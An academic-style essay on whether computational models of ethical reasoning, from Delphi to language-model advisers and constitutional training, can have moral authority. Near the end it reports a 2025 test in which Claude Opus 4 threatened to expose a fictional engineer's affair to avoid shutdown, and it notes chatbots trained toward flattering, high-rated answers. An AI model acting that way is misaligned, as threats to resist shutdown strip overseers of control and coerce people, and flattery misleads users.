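Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and other researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a new approach to moral testing in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, explains their central distinction with help from the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author. They distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. If capital punishment is wrong and Irene opposes it only because her favorite singer does, she performs well on the question but is not competent.

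(Other researchers use the term differently. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles.)

Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, especially if the test questions and discussions of them were in its training data. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations that matter in some contexts and not in others. And norms differ between cultures, which no test can resolve. For the first obstacle, they propose new questions designed to expose a model that only repeats familiar answers. For the second, they suggest varying both relevant and irrelevant features of a case. A lie told to keep a surprise party secret should get a different verdict from an ordinary lie to one's spouse, but the verdict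 should not depend on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

Most existing tests do not measure whether models can report the reasons behind their moral answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 75% compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view of a group of people. Only 48% asked for justifications, and 41% checked whether verdicts were consistent. Almost all the papers used scenarios in which the morally relevant facts were already picked out, so the models did not have to find them.

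Some newer tests score the reasoning as well. Scale AI's *MoReBench* assesses the steps models write while considering 1,000 morally ambiguous scenarios, and finds that the scores are only weakly related to how good the models are at mathematics or programming. But a model can write excellent reasoning that plays no part in its verdict, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) warns that grading the justification may then not measure what it is supposed to. To test whether the reasoning affected the verdict, a researcher would also have to change the considerations it mentions and see whether the verdict changed.

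Under Haas and colleagues' definition, a model can be competent without reporting its reasons accurately. It could respond to the right features every time and still explain its answers badly, like Shafer-Landau's woman who recognizes cruelty disguised as joking but cannot say what she is responding to. Guarini's reflective justification is more demanding because people must be able to use their reasons in argument. A competent model with unfaithful explanations would give Irene good verdicts, but the arguments it offered her would not be what led to those verdicts.

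## What authority a computational model of ethical reasoning can have

If a program's output is that capital punishment is wrong, Irene may wonder whether that gives her any reason to believe it. A source has *normative authority* for a person if it can give her a good reason to accept its moral verdicts. How much authority a program has for Irene depends on what she uses it for and on who has to know that it works.

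### Describing, calculating and advising

A psychologist might use Thagard's network to describe how people reason when they reason well. If the network's output is that Bernardo should not be executed, the psychologist has learned at most what a good reasoner with those beliefs would conclude. Even this requires evidence that the network matches how good reasoners think, which requires first deciding who the good reasoners are. Irene learns little about executions from the result unless she knows that the modeled reasoner starts from beliefs like hers, or better ones.

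Irene could also use the network as a calculator. She enters her own convictions and weights, and it works out which view fits them best. To rely on the result, she must know that she entered her convictions correctly and have reason to trust the arithmetic, though she can leave the details to the programmer. She must also think that coherence justifies moral beliefs, but she need not think that the program is good at ethics. Her brother could enter his own weights and correctly get the opposite verdict from the same program.

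Irene is meant to believe an adviser's verdict because the adviser gave it, so the adviser has to be good at answering moral questions and not just at arithmetic. (*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, 2026) uses the word more modestly, for a system that supports a person's reasoning without making the decision for her.) With a chatbot, Irene may not be able to tell whether she is using a calculator or an adviser. If she describes her convictions and asks what to think about Bernardo, the answer may depend partly on what she wrote and partly on the model's training.

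Guarini argued that a computer could not supply the ranking people lack, because good reasoners of the past had no computers. This counts against the claim that those people ranked sets of beliefs and argued from the ranking. But a researcher can still use a computer to describe their reasoning, just as an astronomer can calculate the orbits of planets that do no calculations.

The argument does not undermine the other two uses. Medieval merchants kept good accounts without spreadsheets, but that is no reason for merchants to avoid spreadsheets now.

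Guarini never rejected computer models of ethics in general. In 2007 he applied his argument to machine ethics, which tries to build machines that can make ethical decisions. He doubted that coherence would be much use in building a machine with *reflective* moral intelligence, meaning one that can consider arguments and counterarguments. But he limited this conclusion by describing an android that gets around about as well as a five-year-old child. It cannot state its moral standards or reflect on them, but it refrains from biting and kicking people and tries to break up fights between children. Guarini granted that the android has a kind of moral intelligence, and said he did not know whether some sort of coherence program could produce it.

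Part of his argument applies to people but not to machines, because a program that calculates W can also report it and use it as a premise. His later doubt that a bare ranking helps anyone understand a verdict applies to both. If a program could output only that its view scored 13 and the rival view 12, it would have full access to its ranking and still be useless in an argument about executions.

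### Where the builders of moral machines looked for authority

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson were among the first to build ethical programs. Their website, Machine Ethics, lists Jeremy (2004), the medical adviser MedEthEx (2006) and GenEth (2012–14), and gives their method in four steps:

1. Collect cases in which people generally agree about which action is better.
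2. Identify the features that matter in these cases, and the duties that correspond to them.
3. Find a principle that balances the duties when they conflict.
4. Build the principle into a machine, which uses it to choose actions and defend them.

Suppose everyone agrees that a nurse should accept a lucid patient's refusal of a flu shot, but should not simply accept a delirious patient's refusal of life-saving antibiotics. A program could look for a principle that gives both answers and apply it to new patients. The principle's authority comes from the agreed cases, and anyone can read it and object to it. But "accept refusals from lucid patients" and "accept refusals that are unlikely to be fatal" both fit the two cases, and they conflict when a lucid patient refuses life-saving antibiotics. More agreed cases would rule out some principles, but Bailey made the general point that any finite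 set of solved problems leaves several possibilities open.

Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker (2017), in *Computational models of ethical decision-making*, rely on coherence instead. They combine reflective equilibrium with the idea that ethical reasoning involves several kinds of coherence, and treat the whole as a constraint-satisfaction problem. A machine can assess several ethical principles at once and resolve conflicts between them according to context. Such a machine has at most the authority of a calculator, because its results depend on weights, and choosing them is an ethical judgment.

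In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium. Researchers would write moral principles as code or formulas, measure people's intuitions about particular cases, and revise the principles or the intuitions wherever they conflict. The intuitions would come from representative samples of experts and the public.

One example is a program that matches donated kidneys to patients. It might start by giving priority to patients in good general health. Researchers might then discover that this disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. They would keep revising and testing the principle until the principles and intuitions agreed. To set the weights, they could ask many people to choose between pairs of patients and adjust the results toward what people would say if they were well informed and unbiased.

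Awad and colleagues hope to arrive at the most coherent, justified and widely acceptable ethical system for AI, but a system can meet one of these goals without meeting the others. A German commission on self-driving cars prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save, while surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. For Awad and colleagues, a key question is who decides whether a machine's behavior is acceptable. They suggest using methods from political philosophy when ethical theory gives no clear answer, but consider the matter largely beyond their article's scope. Until someone answers that question, people whose view is overruled have been given no reason to think that the machine is right.

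Delphi, a program released in 2021, drew on a much larger collection of moral opinions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly by educated white Americans, and describe the work in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They took the idea from Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for common patterns in many people's judgments of many cases. Delphi's answers were often sensitive to context. For example, it classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

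When Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on situations it had not seen, its answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. They also found that Delphi's answers showed pervasive biases and little awareness of other cultures. They write that they do not necessarily endorse the collected judgments as correct, and that Delphi supplies only half of reflective equilibrium because it has no principles to correct widely shared prejudices.

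According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the Allen Institute for AI first billed Delphi as a "moral machine". Visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that the project confused describing moral opinion with making moral judgments. Delphi's builders called it a descriptive system, but the last stage of their plan for a machine ethics system was called "Judge".

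The 92.8% figure measures how well Delphi predicts what certain people would say. To treat Delphi as an adviser, Irene would need a further reason to think that those people are usually right, including about the question she is asking. Many of their judgments are about things nearly everyone agrees on, such as whether it is good to help a friend.

Even a model used only to predict moral opinion can look more accurate than it is. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two older OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations were highly correlated with ratings from 940 people, but clearly different in 52 of the situations. Both can be true because correlation ignores differences in scale. If a model rated every act twice as good or bad as people did, the correlation would be perfect, but every rating other than zero would be wrong.

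Researchers now build advisers from general-purpose language models. Kim and Ahn's system uses five models from different companies to carry out a 20-step procedure. It forms an initial judgment about a dilemma and checks that judgment against ethical principles. If the two conflict, the system explores alternatives and scores the considerations for and against each, and it can end by explaining why no resolution is possible. If the two agree, it skips most of the steps, so a bad judgment may escape scrutiny if the system happens to retrieve principles that support it.

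Kim and Ahn ran four versions of the system 500 times each. The versions that used several models scored higher than the simpler ones on giving reasons and on agreement with ethical norms. But language models assigned the scores, so Kim and Ahn say the results can be used to compare the versions but don't show that any of the advice is right. In an earlier test of the procedure, five human experts gave it an average of 3.85 out of 5, while the models gave it 4.25. Kim and Ahn hold that the system's outputs gain normative standing only through the human deliberation they inform, so the system is an aid to reasoning and not an authority.

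Alethic Research's *Doing Ethics with AI* proposes a formal procedure for finding "the most coherently justified policy". The procedure tests how far candidate policies converge, drawing on public preferences, expert judgments and ethical frameworks. If the public and the experts disagree about executions, for example, the result will depend on how much weight each group's views get, and a measure of convergence cannot settle what those weights should be.

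### Whether a good record is enough

An externalist can say that a program might be an authority even if nobody can show that it is. If a program is right about nearly all moral questions, Irene could become justified in opposing executions by believing its answers, much as Alston's newspaper reader learns the local news. On this view, neither she nor the programmer has to know how reliable the program is.

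A program could be reliable about ethics without anyone being able to confirm it. The usual objection, that ethics has no agreed answers against which to check a program's record, therefore does not by itself refute the externalist. But Irene has to choose which program to ask. Suppose two programs both give the accepted answer in 100 settled cases but opposite answers to 20 disputed yes-or-no questions. If each disputed question has a right answer, exactly one program is right each time, so their average accuracy on those questions is 50%. Their perfect records on the settled cases do not help her choose between them.

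Settled moral cases rule out some advisers, such as one that approves of torturing people for fun. A harder test would be whether a program can improve on the opinions it learned from. For example, researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1750 and ask it about slavery. If its answers condemned slavery more firmly than most of its sources did, that would be some evidence that it could also improve on today's opinions. The test assumes that the modern verdict on slavery is correct, but few people would object to that.

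Agreement among several programs would also be weaker evidence than it might seem to Irene. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their answers are not fully independent.

A program can also earn trust by giving reasons that Irene can assess. Suppose it shows her that she condemns killing the defenceless but approves of air strikes on sleeping soldiers. She can see for herself that these conflict, so she does not need to know whether the program is reliable. Nor does its explanation have to be faithful, since a good argument is still good even if it played no part in producing the program's verdict. She also gains some of the understanding that Hills thinks people lack when they merely defer.

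However, Irene is then relying on the argument, not on the program's authority. A book could have given her the same reason. She also has to trust the program to select considerations fairly, because she cannot assess the ones it leaves out. If it gives her five sound reasons against executions and omits six sound reasons in favor, she will find each reason it gives sound and still be misled about which side is stronger.

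She could check the selection occasionally, as a client might ask an accountant to show the working for a few entries. If the program has repeatedly raised objections to her views that she had overlooked and later accepted, she has some reason to take seriously a new objection that she cannot fully assess. She must be a fairly good judge of arguments for this to work, but she does not need agreed answers to every moral question. It would not work with a program that mostly tells users what they want to hear.

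### Deferring to a machine

Many people find pure moral deference strange, and it seems just as strange when the adviser is a machine. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's influential proposal for an artificial moral adviser largely avoids this problem. As Kim and Ahn describe it, the adviser is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but works from the individual user's values and helps her reach reflective equilibrium. In the terms used here, it is closer to a calculator, and if Irene's brother has bad values, it will help him apply them consistently.

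Kim and Ahn review several objections to artificial moral advisers. One is that nobody can turn moral knowledge into a complete set of principles without exceptions, which limits how good any such adviser can be. This objection is strongest against programs that apply fixed rules. A language model can answer a question without a complete list of principles, though it may still answer badly. Another objection is that most designs treat people's values as fixed, when they change with context and experience. An adviser that works from what Irene valued last year might hold her to a view she has good reason to abandon.

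*Limitations of Computational Morality* raises the problem of interpreting moral concepts. Which principles and judgments a person accepts depends on her background ideas about things like the self, agency and harm. If Irene tells a program that she opposes harming the defenceless, the program has to interpret "harm", and its interpretation can determine whether life imprisonment counts. Awad and colleagues raise the practical worry that people who rely too much on moral AI may become less likely to develop their own moral reasoning. That would be a serious loss even if the machine's advice were excellent, since people need some skill in moral reasoning to notice when it is not.

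### Why high ratings are not authority

People often think that chatbots give good moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 900 people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that people rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

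According to Scientific American, an early version of the paper concluded that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The published title claims only *perceived* expertise, which is all the ratings can show. If Irene rates the advice that agrees with her as more correct, her rating reflects what she already believed, and a chatbot could be rated above Appiah for giving more popular answers.

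The style of the advice could matter too. In another study, people compared moral explanations by ChatGPT-4 and by university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in response that the models' apparent advantage comes from their style. This explanation is less obvious for Dillion's study, because Appiah writes very well.

Companies train chatbots partly to give answers that people rate highly. People give high ratings to good moral advice, but also to confidence, warmth and agreement. A high public rating is therefore weaker evidence of good moral advice for a chatbot than for an adviser who wasn't trained to get high ratings.

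The ratings still have some value, because people can often recognize a good answer they could not have produced, as a reader can recognize a good proof. Dillion's results suggest that many people would find GPT-4o's advice thoughtful and worth considering. But the ratings would support its authority on disputed questions only if raters could be shown to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and showing this raises the difficulty about agreed answers again.

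People can also trust good advice too little. Kim and Ahn cite research in which people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, especially when the advice was utilitarian. If an adviser has good grounds for its advice, this distrust does not weaken those grounds.

### Reflective equilibrium in the training of language models

Aligning a language model means training it to behave in line with human values or intentions. Anthropic has done this partly with a *constitution*, a written list of principles. In the original method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using the principles. A model then judges which answers fit the principles better, and those judgments guide further training.

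Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares aligning a language model to the search for wide reflective equilibrium. The text a model first learns from corresponds to a person's unfiltered moral reactions, and the examples and ratings that people select for later training correspond to considered judgments. Testers who try to provoke bad behavior are looking for counterexamples. Brophy's main criticism is that developers revise the model's answers to fit the constitution but don't revise the constitution when it leads to a bad answer.

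Brophy suggests software that checks for contradictions between a model's moral judgments, its principles and various ethical theories, and combines the results into a "Moral Disequilibrium Index". Persistent incoherence would trigger a review of the constitution under human oversight. He writes that "designers, not the model, perform genuine reflective critique." So designers, perhaps after consulting the public, would also have to judge whether the constitution, the judgments and the background theories fit together well enough.

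This gives the designers Irene's problem on a much larger scale. A model may give millions of moral answers, and no group of people can survey them all. An index of contradictions would help the designers find local conflicts, but not determine whether a very different constitution would be more coherent overall. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* expresses doubt that anyone ever reaches an ideal equilibrium and describes "resting points" instead. The designers could settle for a resting point, and they could know they had reached one once they had dealt with every conflict they had found so far.

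Brophy also hopes that the virtues of the process, such as checking for errors and being willing to revise principles, will help justify its results. One problem with how he applies the comparison is that he treats the constitution sometimes as a set of principles and sometimes as a background theory. Daniels requires background theories to have some support of their own. Brophy acknowledges that, for the model, a constitution is a set of instructions from its designers and not an independently verified theory. If so, agreement between the model's answers and the constitution does little to support either.

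Even a well-justified constitution would not by itself justify Irene in believing the model. The equilibrium belongs to the designers, so it bears first on whether the designers are justified in accepting the constitution. It supports a verdict about Bernardo only if the model also follows the constitution and applies it correctly to his case. Brophy describes a 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down, although its developers had trained it to be harmless.

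Users can also supply the principles themselves. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained models to reason about how to follow whatever principles they are given during use. On principles that had not appeared in training, these models' answers won between 82.5% and 94.7% of comparisons with answers from models that simply had the principles in their instructions. This could make a language model a better calculator for Irene, who could enter her principle about the defenceless in ordinary English. But the method trains models to follow principles, so their answers would not necessarily show her that one of her verdicts gave her reason to revise the principle.

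Another approach is to make a model's answers more coherent without consulting anyone. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) connects such methods with reflective equilibrium. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the probability the model gives to all of them together. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the answer that killing a defenceless person is wrong and, given that answer, 0.7 to the answer that capital punishment is wrong. The probability of both is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is more than half, so this is the most coherent pair of answers. A large problem has too many combinations to compare, so the algorithm repeatedly picks a question and answers it again, given all the other current answers.

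Qiu and colleagues prove that, among a broad class of methods for learning from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, this kind of coherence gives the highest guaranteed accuracy, provided that the model's initial probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. This helps explain why models can improve at some tasks without further feedback. In ethics, the difficulty is meeting that condition. If the model had learned from people who mostly defend executions, the 0.7 might have been 0.3. The most coherent pair would then combine the principle about the defenceless with approval of capital punishment, again with a probability of 0.56. The theorem would support trusting that answer only if those people were a good guide to what is right.
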